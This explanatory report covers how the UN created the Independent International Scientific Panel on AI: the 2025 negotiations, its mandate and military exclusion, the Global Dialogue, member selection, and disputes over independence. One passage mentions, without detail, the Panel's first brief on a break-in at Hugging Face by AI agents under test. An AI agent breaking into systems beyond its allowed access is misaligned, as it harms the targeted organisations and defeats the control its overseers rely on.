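# The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI: creation and mandate

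## How governments came to create the Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) is a United Nations body of 40 experts who weigh and summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and report once a year. UN member states created it on 26 August 2025 by adopting General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly forum where governments and others receive the Panel's report.

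Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can only make recommendations to states, which they do not have to follow. Its decisions are binding within the UN itself, where it can create bodies, write their mandates, instruct the Secretary-General and set the budget. The Assembly could therefore create the Panel, but it could not require any government or company to provide data or take account of the findings.

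The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution creating the Panel without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to the UN's summary of the meeting. Under this procedure, which diplomats call consensus, the Assembly's president checks that no state objects and declares the text adopted. This leaves no record of which states supported the text and which simply chose not to object. Any state can instead request a recorded vote, which lists each country's yes, no or abstention. The United States did so at the same meeting for a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, which passed by 114 to 1 with 19 abstentions. The consensus on the Panel ended in February 2026, when the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing its members, as Desmarais (2026) reported.

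### The idea of an "IPCC for AI"

People who wanted an international panel on AI usually had the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in mind as a model. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988 to assess existing climate research, not to conduct its own. Scientists weigh the published literature and write the reports. Governments help to set the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that one cycle takes six to seven years. Much of the quarrel in 2025 was about whether an AI panel should copy the role of scientists in the IPCC without also copying the role of governments.

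Canada and France made the first serious attempt in December 2018, when they announced an International Panel on AI. The French government's draft fact sheet, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, describes a steering committee with seats for states, industry, scientists and civil society, plus working groups, a secretariat and a yearly plenary of experts. Participating countries would commit to "consider and advance" the panel's observations. The United States resisted the plan within the G7, and the Global Partnership on AI emerged instead in June 2020, with 15 founding members and a secretariat at the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies. It ran practical projects but did not assess the science for all governments.

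The idea came back after the release of ChatGPT. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called in the *Financial Times* for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. In August 2024 researchers at the Carnegie Endowment and the University of Oxford argued for two parallel assessments, a broad one under the UN and a narrower one on the risks of advanced AI, led by scientists outside the UN. Something like the narrower one already existed. After the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the British government had commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair what became the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, so anyone proposing a UN panel now had to explain what it would add.

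The main advocate at the UN was the Secretary-General, António Guterres. In June 2023 he spoke favourably of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but noted that only member states could create one. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI that July, he suggested a new UN body and named the IPCC as one possible model. He also set up a Scientific Advisory Board, which the UN's *FAQ* on the Panel describes as an internal group advising him and other senior officials across all disciplines. Bengio, later one of the Panel's first two co-chairs, became involved with the UN through the board, but it was never meant to inform governments.

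### The High-Level Advisory Body's argument

Guterres's most consequential step was to convene the High-Level Advisory Body on 26 October 2023. Its 39 experts, from 33 countries, had a year to recommend how the world should govern AI. The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2024), on 19 September 2024. It had consulted more than 2,000 participants, according to the UN (2024).

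Supporters of a panel argued that governments have to cooperate on AI because its raw materials, data and effects cross borders, and because nobody understands the systems well enough to control them fully or predict how they will develop. To cooperate, governments need a shared picture of what AI can do and where the dangers lie. They lack one because so much of the knowledge sits with the companies that can afford large AI labs. If each country tried to catch up separately, they would duplicate effort and split the results. Supporters therefore saw a common assessment as a global public good that governments could pay for most efficiently together. They wanted the UN to host it because every country belongs to the UN, and because researchers from rival countries and firms might talk more freely in what the Advisory Body called a "safe harbour". The Advisory Body's members cited the IPCC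 and the UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation as precedents.

The Advisory Body supported these arguments by counting how many countries had joined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the African group and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western group. The count is weaker evidence for a science panel than it looks, because it includes G7 and G20 texts, which most countries were never in a position to sign, and because it measures who took part when governments wrote principles. The Advisory Body believed that scientific assessments suffer from the same imbalance in how people scope, fund and conduct them, but the count does not cover those assessments. The argument from unequal information supports the panel more strongly.

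The panel it recommended would consist of unpaid experts from many disciplines, serving in their personal capacity. They would write an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. They would also write quarterly digests on uses of AI for the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's development targets for 2030) and further reports when new risks appeared.

Six other proposals came with it:

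- a twice-yearly policy dialogue on AI governance, which would discuss the panel's reports;
- an exchange for technical standards;
- a network of centres to train people and share computing power and data;
- a global fund for AI, to help countries that cannot afford those things;
- a global framework for AI training data;
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

The Advisory Body suggested that the fund should be roughly $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies, and noted that this was less than 1 per cent of estimated private investment in AI in 2023. It also discussed an international AI agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but deferred the idea to a time when the risks might be more acute.

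### From recommendation to commitment

Three days after the report appeared, on 22 September 2024, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. Paragraph 56, reproduced by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, commits them to establish a multidisciplinary panel "with balanced geographic representation" and to start a Global Dialogue. Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the Panel the "direct product" of the Advisory Body's recommendation. The dates suggest a somewhat looser connection, because governments had been negotiating the Compact for months with the Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023 available to them, and the final report came too late to have much influence. Member states gave less support to the proposed global fund, asking the Secretary-General only to take that recommendation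 into account.

Two earlier Assembly resolutions had made the commitment easier. In March 2024 the United States sponsored resolution 78/265, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and in July China sponsored resolution 78/311, on helping countries build AI capacity. Both passed without a vote. The Advisory Body took them as a sign that the leading AI powers accepted the UN as a forum for including countries left out elsewhere.

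### The 2025 negotiation

The Compact left open how many members the Panel would have, who would pick them and whom they would answer to. The president of the Assembly, Philémon Yang, gave these questions to two "co-facilitators", Héctor Gómez of Spain and Maritza Chan of Costa Rica, both ambassadors, who would chair the talks and write the drafts. They held the first meeting on 17 January 2025 (Spain's Foreign Ministry, *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations*, 2025).

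Oweke negotiated for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries. In February the Group of 77 (2025) asked for a model "akin to the IPCC", with a plenary of government representatives, a Bureau (the leadership) elected by member states, and working groups of independent scientists. The bloc also wanted the Panel to be able to commission studies where research on developing countries was missing. In March the Group of 77 "strongly" rejected a selection committee, which it thought unnecessary if governments elected the Bureau, and called for fellowships or training programmes like the IPCC's scholarships. These demands rested on a reasonable argument about legitimacy. Governments are more likely to use an assessment if they helped to frame its questions, and countries with few AI researchers have reason to fear that a panel selected on scientific merit alone will come mostly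 from a few rich countries.

Western governments wanted only the scientific half. Oweke writes that the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel through which governments might influence the Panel. The European Union later said that it had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first. The best argument for this position comes from the IPCC, where approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised, and a panel on AI can hardly wait six years for a report. Oweke's account comes from one side of the negotiations. He recalls his bloc asking for a "tenuous link" with governments, which is much milder than the plenary and elected Bureau in the bloc's statements of February and March. Either the bloc softened its demand during the talks or he remembers it as milder than it was.

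Both camps wanted to protect the Panel from large technology companies and to keep the UN's own agencies out of its substantive work.

The drafts show how the co-facilitators steered between the two positions.

| Text (2025) | Members | Who chooses them | Governments' regular access to the Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | No number yet | Open nominations, with a selection committee | Through the Global Dialogue |
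| Zero draft, 19 March | 20 lead experts and 40 advisers | Secretary-General appoints the 20; Assembly elects the 40 | Through the Global Dialogue |
| Revision 1, 15 May | 40 | Committee of 20: governments nominate and elect half, Secretary-General appoints half | A "Plenary on AI", twice a year, with input to the Panel |
| Revision 2, 4 June | 40 | Assembly appoints from the Secretary-General's "closed list"; due consideration for nominations by states and others | One exchange a year in the Assembly |
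| Revision 3, 24 June | 40; at most two per nationality; no UN staff | As in revision 2, without the word "closed" | Up to two exchanges a year |
| Revision 4, 17 July | 40; at most two per affiliation; no UN staff | As in revision 3, without any mention of states' nominations | Up to two exchanges a year |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | 40; at most two per nationality or affiliation; no UN staff | Assembly appoints from the Secretary-General's list; due consideration for states' nominations | Up to two exchanges a year |

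The co-facilitators started close to the Western position in the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Revision 1 came closest to the developing countries' model. It included a Plenary on AI, which CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, describes in *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) as a standing offshoot of the General Assembly that could discuss the Panel's work and feed into it. Three weeks later, both the Plenary and the appointment committee had been dropped.

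Revision 2 seems to have had little support outside the Western group. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported in June that the Group of 77 and China had said they could not support it. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, also objected, but because the new appointment process gave states too much power. The two complaints are compatible, because revision 2 removed both governments' means of guiding the Panel once it was at work and the independent committee that might have kept governments and the Secretary-General from choosing the members between themselves.

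From then on, most concessions went to the developing countries, but they were small, and no later draft restored the plenary. Revision 3 added a second yearly exchange with the Assembly and a paragraph linking the Panel's work to capacity-building. Revision 4 removed the duty to consider member states' nominations. The final text restored it, but without the "other nominations" that had appeared alongside it in June.

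The wording on the secretariat changed for a different reason. The zero draft, which the International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, reproduced with comments (ICC, 2025), named three sources of support: the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. The names were gone by revision 2, and from revision 3 the text referred to the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI. Oweke says this happened because UN entities compete for mandates and shrinking donor money, and governments did not want to give ODET the job. ODET now coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from ITU and UNESCO.

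The chamber wanted a clear statement that the Panel would do no new research. The elements paper had mentioned "targeted research" on capacity gaps, and the Group of 77 and China had wanted commissioned studies. But from revision 1 onwards, the Panel's task was to synthesise and analyse existing work, as business had asked.

Governments also argued over what the Global Dialogue should lead to. Revision 3 provided for a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance, a contentious idea according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). Revision 4 reduced this to a negotiated declaration. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, will only hold consultations on "common understandings".

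### How the military exclusion hardened

The clause on military AI, by contrast, grew stricter with each draft. It is in the preamble, the opening part of a resolution that recalls earlier decisions.

In revision 2 of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, the phrase "non-military domain" described only the field in which the Global Digital Compact's commitments applied. The draft did not explicitly limit the panel to that domain, though a reader could infer the limit because the panel originated in the Compact. Revision 3 applied the phrase to the resolution itself, which now "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain and "does not touch" its development or use for military purposes. This still left a gap, because a resolution can leave out military AI without forbidding the body it creates to study it.

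Revision 4 of the UN General Assembly text limits both the resolution and "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to "the non-military domain", and no longer uses the weak verb "focuses". Between 17 July and the adoption on 26 August, the only change negotiators made to the clause was to replace "this resolution" with "the present resolution".

Global Partners Digital had already objected in June, when the wording was at its mildest. It feared that the limit would exclude many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses, despite their plain consequences for human rights. Later drafts made this concern more pressing. Governments did, however, have other places to discuss military AI. In April 2025, during these talks, Security Council members held an informal meeting on AI and international security, where the EU spoke about autonomy in weapons systems (EEAS's *EU Statement*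 (2025)).

### Adoption

The president of the Assembly put the text forward in his own name, and it passed without a vote. *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, called the consensus a sign of "broad support from the international community". It showed at least that no delegation wanted to force a vote, including the United States, although the American delegate forced one on another text at the same meeting.

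Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, said the outcome "sends a strong signal to the world" that the UN can still deal with fast-moving technology, and highlighted the Panel's scientific independence. In a statement (UN, 2025), Guterres called the Panel a "crucial bridge" between AI research and policymaking and promised an open call for candidates shortly.

Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, thanked Kenya for representing the bloc through eight months of talks and joined the consensus. He warned that the bloc's "considerable flexibility" did not mean it would give up its core priorities. He named capacity-building first, then a meaningful part in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity for both bodies "under a strong intergovernmental framework".

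## What the mandate allows and excludes

The first numbered paragraph of UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out most of what the Panel may do. Besides the yearly report, the Panel's members may publish thematic briefs when they think them necessary. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, and up to three vice-chairs. They may form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The co-chairs update the General Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year.

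The resolution makes the briefs part of the yearly report, but the Panel issues them separately and chooses their subjects and dates. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) listed the environment, child safety and financial markets among likely subjects. The first brief, published on 21 September, covered a different subject, a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), which announced the brief, describes the text as an "advance unedited version".

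The Panel's first exchange with the Assembly took place on 19 June 2026. The European Union suggested nine subjects for briefs, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Governments can make such suggestions, but the resolution does not let them give the Panel orders. The Panel nonetheless offers, near the end of its preliminary report, to "take on new tasks as set by Member States".

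### Assessment, recommendation and regulation

A scientific assessment only weighs and summarises existing studies, so the Panel has no authority to run experiments on AI models or commission new research. Its work must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means that the Panel identifies evidence relevant to the choices governments face and leaves the choices to them.

The mandate allows the Panel to assess evidence, but not to conduct research, make recommendations or regulate. The Panel made an assessment when it drew on published work to write, in its preliminary report, that the companies building the most advanced AI largely design the safety tests for it. An outside laboratory that tested a model would be doing research. If the Panel had added that every state should require outside audits, it would have made a recommendation, and a law requiring them would be regulation.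 The UN likewise describes the Panel as a body that will not "set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can regulate anything, but the United States still objected. When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, the American delegate urged the UN to return to its core missions "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle" new technologies, according to the UN (2026). This objection misdescribes the Panel's powers. It makes more sense as a worry about where the talks might lead, because the resolution also asks governments to look for common ground on AI governance.

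Developing countries pushed for recommendations. On 19 June Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China asked for practical ones. India and Switzerland wanted the Panel to stay out of policy. Bengio answered that the Panel makes no recommendations, because doing so would politicise it very quickly and make it hard to stick to the evidence. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, was less strict a few minutes later, saying "we recommend, but you must create and implement policies".

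The Panel has also come close to prescribing policy in print. Its preliminary report calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between AI developers, states and scientists, and suggests that the global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General "may help". Both phrases are mild, but each favours a particular UN project. The choice of evidence can also steer policy, more subtly, and careful wording cannot prevent this. Bengio told the Assembly that members had highlighted the parts of the literature that matter for policy decisions, and deciding what matters takes some judgement about policy.

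The restriction to existing research also limits what the Panel can report. The Panel notes that studies of AI's effects come mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. Indonesia asked it to work with researchers from developing countries and to use more regional case studies. Members can look harder for such studies, but where none exist they can only record the gap. Bengio also warned that studies take months or years while companies release the technology immediately, so governments will sometimes have to act before good evidence exists.

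### The military exclusion in practice

The preamble limits the Panel's work to "the non-military domain", and the Panel treats this limit as firm. The preliminary report leaves out military uses of AI and lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. It also leaves out chemical and biological misuse to the extent that the risks "concern military domain".

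This is a hard case because the knowledge is the same whoever uses it. Suppose a study found that an AI model could guide people through making a dangerous virus. The finding would be relevant to both a terrorist group and an army's secret weapons programme. As the Panel reads its mandate, members may discuss the terrorists but not the army. They have listed misuse by "non-State actors" among the gaps in the evidence. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise such people need, but scientists do not yet understand how large the risk is.

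The Panel decides what its mandate covers according to who uses the technology and for what. On 19 June, after Russia had insisted that the Panel keep to purely non-military matters, Bengio applied this distinction to cyberattacks. He set aside military applications but said the report would cover the questions that the same capabilities raise about criminals and terrorists.

This works fairly well for research on novices, since states already employ trained weapons scientists and gain less from help for beginners. But it excludes the question of whether AI could help an experienced state laboratory build more dangerous weapons, which may be just as important. Some cases are also hard to classify, such as hackers who work for an intelligence service and attack hospitals, or a government that passes tools to an armed group. Neither the resolution nor the Panel's short paragraph on the subject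 defines "military domain", so members will presumably have to decide case by case.

The exclusion does not stop the Panel from commenting on security. When it announced its September brief, the Panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming "a matter of collective security", a phrase diplomats associate with the Security Council.

### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue is where governments are supposed to take up the Panel's evidence and argue about what to do. The resolution gives it seven themes:

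- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- gaps in countries' capacity to use and develop AI;
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
- whether different countries' governance approaches can work together;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN event. In July 2026 it met in Geneva alongside the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* set aside one hour on the first morning for the Panel's report. The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027.

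The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, again one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Dialogue and grouped its discussions under four themes, as Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported. In October 2026 the president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea to co-chair the second.

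The new co-chairs must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". This is harder than writing a summary, which two co-chairs can do on their own authority, because governments have to agree. The resolution does not specify what form the common understandings should take, how governments should adopt them or what happens if the talks fail. If the co-chairs seek consensus, as is usual in such talks, a single government could block the text or remove its substance, and the United States has already called the Dialogue an overreach.

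Writing for the Center on International Cooperation, Joris de Mooij (2026) suggests in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* that the co-chairs use the Panel's work as a scientific guide for these consultations. That seems sensible, though the timing is tight. Bengio expects the first full annual report in 2027. If the Panel presents it in May, as the design implies, governments will have only the preliminary report and the briefs for most of their consultations.

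### The 2027 review

The common understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, which de Mooij dates to September 2027. The Assembly may also decide at that review whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. That decision could come about 17 months before the first Panel members' terms end on 11 February 2029.

The resolution uses the word "may" about the Panel's continuation, so the Assembly could let the matter pass without a decision. The text sets no end date, but it also doesn't guarantee renewal or explicitly provide for a second group of members. The UN calls the Panel a "standing" mechanism, which slightly overstates its permanence, since its founders put its continuation on the agenda after two years.

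Abolition looks unlikely for now. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, and the American position would need far more support than it had then. A change to the mandate seems more plausible. The Group of 77 and China could ask again for a stronger role for governments, and others could seek clearer rules on conflicts of interest or a narrower military exclusion. The Panel will probably publish its first full report a few months before the review, in which the governments that read the report will decide the Panel's future. Members serve in a personal capacity and may not care much about that, but the timing could affect how bluntly they write.

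### How the Panel compares with other bodies

The bodies most similar to the panel are the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). Governments have much the same role in both. Oweke explains in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that a plenary of all member states decides on the rules of procedure in each body.

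The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chairs, is closer to the Panel in subject and speed. An international panel of experts advises him, according to the UK government. The OECD, which formed an integrated partnership with the Global Partnership on AI in July 2024, regularly publishes policy and economic work and runs a database of AI incidents. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization as a way for governments to coordinate development, rules and standards. This purpose makes the proposal closer to the Global Dialogue than to the Panel.

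| Body | Who commissions it | Who approves its text | How often it reports | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Panel | UN General Assembly | Its own members | Yearly, with briefs in between | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| IPCC | Member governments | Governments approve the summaries for policymakers | Every six to seven years | Climate science, impacts and responses |
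| IPBES | Member governments | Governments approve the summaries for policymakers | About every three years | Biodiversity and ecosystem services |
| *International AI Safety Report* | UK government, after the 2023 summit | The chair and the expert writers | Roughly yearly | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
| OECD with the Global Partnership on AI | Member governments | OECD committees, for many official reports | No single cycle | AI policy, economic effects, incidents |
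| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed in 2025 | China, inviting other governments | Not specified in the proposal | Not specified in the proposal | Cooperation on development, rules and standards |

The IPCC also began with a mandate much closer to policy than the AI Panel's. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), a paper about a planned panel on drug-resistant infections, reports that in 1988 the General Assembly wanted the IPCC to cover possible elements of a future climate convention. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, served as a basis for the treaty negotiations. Governments gave the AI Panel no comparable task in 2025.

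### What speed and independence cost

Oweke argues that the slow cycles of the older panels serve a purpose because they leave time for extensive review of drafts. He adds that the AI Panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Governments also don't approve the AI Panel's text, so they can disown or ignore it more easily than a summary they had approved line by line.

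The preliminary report gives some support to the worry about review. The Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026, and the report was due on 1 July. Ressa said that they had roughly a month to debate its contents. The report contains small errors, such as a reference to an "OECD–general purpose AI partnership", apparently a wrong expansion of GPAI, the usual abbreviation for the Global Partnership on AI. Such errors do not discredit the findings, but outside reviewers tend to catch them.

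The counterargument, made in 2025, is that a panel on AI cannot take six years over a report. A report begun when ChatGPT came out, in November 2022, would appear in late 2028. The United Nations University (2025) argued that technologies like AI need faster reporting cycles, which traditional panels have not fully developed. The Panel's own figures support this, since the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test written to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. In November 2026, four months after the report, Anthropic announced a score of 74 per cent for a new model working with tools. Each round of government approval also gives unwilling states a chance to weaken the wording.

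The reply is a convincing argument against copying the IPCC but a less convincing one against adding more review, because outside experts can comment on a draft in weeks and governments can comment without holding a veto. Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel might set up a way to consult experts and others beyond its members. If it did so before the 2027 report, it could recover some of the lost scrutiny without giving up much speed. Government ownership of the report is harder to recover, and two meetings a year with the Assembly do little to replace a plenary.

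### Rules of procedure

The resolution contains almost no rules on how the Panel should work. Oweke attributes this to political expediency, arguing that governments adopted a vague text because they could not agree on detailed principles. The co-chairs and vice-chairs therefore have to both write and administer the rules.

On the day of the appointments, the United Kingdom's delegate urged the Panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to make those procedures public. On 19 June, the British delegate again asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology, and also asked how members and non-members shared the drafting.

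The co-chairs described much of the process that day. Members ranked the seven working groups by preference and chose where to contribute, and any member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. Volunteer facilitators kept each group on schedule. The whole Panel met weekly, and a smaller editorial group, formed after a meeting in Madrid in April, made urgent decisions. At the end, each member could sign off on the text or refuse, and nobody refused. A refusal would have appeared at the end of the report but could not have stopped publication.

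That procedure is reasonable, but the oral account of it is incomplete. Bengio spoke of including points on which a "sufficient majority" agreed, but did not say how large that majority had to be. The preliminary report claims a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which findings members disagreed on. Neither co-chair answered the British question about publication.

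A week after the report came out, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) asked the Panel to publish how it assesses evidence, selects priorities, defines consensus and treats minority views. As of early December 2026, the Panel does not appear to have published any rules of procedure. Bengio has worked under public rules before, on the safety report he chairs. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out principles and procedures for that report more than three months before the interim version appeared, including that the process should be "open and publicly known".

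## How members are chosen and how independent they are

Panel members were chosen through an open competition, a review by three UN bodies and a single vote on the whole list. The competition ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Candidates filled in an online form and emailed a CV in English of up to three pages. The post is unpaid. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) asked for experts in AI, in its applications (such as health, farming and transport) and in related fields such as ethics, public policy and international law.

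Anyone could apply, but Algeria's higher education ministry wanted to validate candidates before they applied to the UN. According to a notice from the University of Jijel (2025), each regional conference could submit seven applications and the national research directorate ten, all by 20 October. No Algerian was appointed to the Panel. Other governments had a similar incentive to organise their candidates, since resolution 79/325 promises "due consideration" to states' nominations.

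More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN, and about one in 65 got a place. ITU, UNESCO and ODET reviewed the applications. Guterres called this an "independent review" in his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. That overstates its independence, because ODET's head reports to Guterres and the same three bodies now help to staff the Panel's secretariat. Guterres sent the Assembly his list of 40 names on 4 February 2026, eight days before the vote.

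The public criteria for choosing members were expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and regional and gender balance. The UN's *FAQ* repeats these criteria but doesn't explain how the reviewers weighed expertise against regional balance, how long the shortlist was, or which of the 40 members had a government's backing.

### Who got a place

The list is within the resolution's limits. It has 19 women and 21 men, and IISD (2026), a sustainable development institute, counted two members each from China, Germany and the United States. The other 34 countries have one each. According to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two members, the most allowed from one affiliation.

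Sorting the members by the UN's regional groups gives a less even picture.

| Regional group (the United States counted as Western) | Member states | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 |

The Western group has 15 per cent of UN member states but more than a third of the panel's members. The resolution asks for "balanced geographic representation" without defining it. Choosing members by their publications alone would probably have made the panel more lopsided.

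Nationality is also a poor guide to where members work. Of the eight from African countries, three work at Princeton, ETH Zurich and Dalhousie University in Canada. A fourth, Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso, is a professor in Luxembourg who also co-founded an AI centre at a university in his home country. Eight members have a post at an American university, although the UN lists only two as American. Developing countries wanted members who know places that published research covers badly. Nationality doesn't guarantee that knowledge, although researchers who emigrate often keep close ties with home, as Bissyandé has.

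About three-quarters of the members are computer scientists of some kind. The exceptions include the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online, and Bilal Mateen, who trained as a physician. Leslie Teo, a former chief economist of the Singaporean investment fund GIC, seems to be the only economist. One economist is few for a body that has to assess how AI affects jobs and wages.

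At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. Ressa co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. She told the Assembly in June that she had once received an average of 90 hate messages an hour and that her government had tried to jail her. Their countries, Canada and the Philippines, satisfy the rule on developed and developing countries. The UN's list of members shows no vice-chairs.

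### The vote and the American objection

The UN reported that the Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, in a recorded vote requested by the United States. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 states did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", according to Newsday (2026). She said the United States would work on AI with "like-minded nations" and would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained about the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

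The argument about competence is the weakest of these. The Panel has no authority over AI, and no one could cede any to it. Less than six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating the Panel pass without a vote. Governments may change their minds, though, and Lovelace objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which leaves open whether a different list of members would have satisfied her.

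Her worry about authoritarian influence is slightly better founded. China and Russia together have three of the 40 members, and no member can veto the report. But a few reluctant people can still make a text more cautious when the group writing it wants consensus. Ressa more or less conceded this on 19 June, though she was talking about scientists in general, not any country. According to UN Transcripts, she said that consensus "has a cost" and that governments should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

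The Americans were largely right that the selection lacked transparency. Mexico's delegate praised the "profound sense of reflection and diligence" behind it, but nobody explained in more detail how it had worked.

Most of the Panel's defenders instead addressed who gets a say in AI. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and repeated the bloc's call for the "fair inclusion of developing countries". Spain's delegate argued that AI creates an interdependence that no state can govern alone. Neither argument would persuade a government that leads in AI and prefers to choose its own partners.

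The United States does not appear to have changed its position on the Panel since. Its vote had no effect on the two American members, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. Both helped write the July report.

### Independence from governments

In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke distinguishes independence from governments, from the private sector and from the UN itself. The formal protection is strongest against governments, which do not approve the Panel's text. Members serve in a personal capacity and are UN "experts on mission", a legal status for outsiders who do a job for the organisation. According to the Panel's preliminary report, each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. A 1946 UN convention gives experts on mission immunity for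 what they say and write in that work.

A promise to refuse instructions does little to make members independent if they already know what their employer wants. This was in effect Ukraine's objection to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Ukraine supported the Panel and joined the European Union's statement welcoming it, but abstained because of him. Its delegate said that Russia had nominated Neznamov and that he had close links with Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank".

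The delegate exaggerated Neznamov's job. Neznamov is Sberbank's managing director for "human-centric AI", but he does not run the bank. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Still, the state controls Sberbank, and the bank develops its own AI models, one of which appears in the preliminary report's reference list. His position therefore creates the conflict of interest that Ukraine alleged, regardless of how he acts.

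It would be hard to write a rule that excluded a Russian state bank manager from the Panel without also excluding other members with government ties. Yutaka Matsuo chairs the expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Qinghua Lu works for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Jian Wang directs Zhejiang Lab in China. Governments employ or consult many of the people who know most about AI, so a ban on such ties would have kept some of the best candidates off the Panel. These members differ in how safely they could contradict the government at home. A professor in Tokyo can probably do so at less risk than a manager at a Russian state bank, but disclosure forms don't measure that risk.

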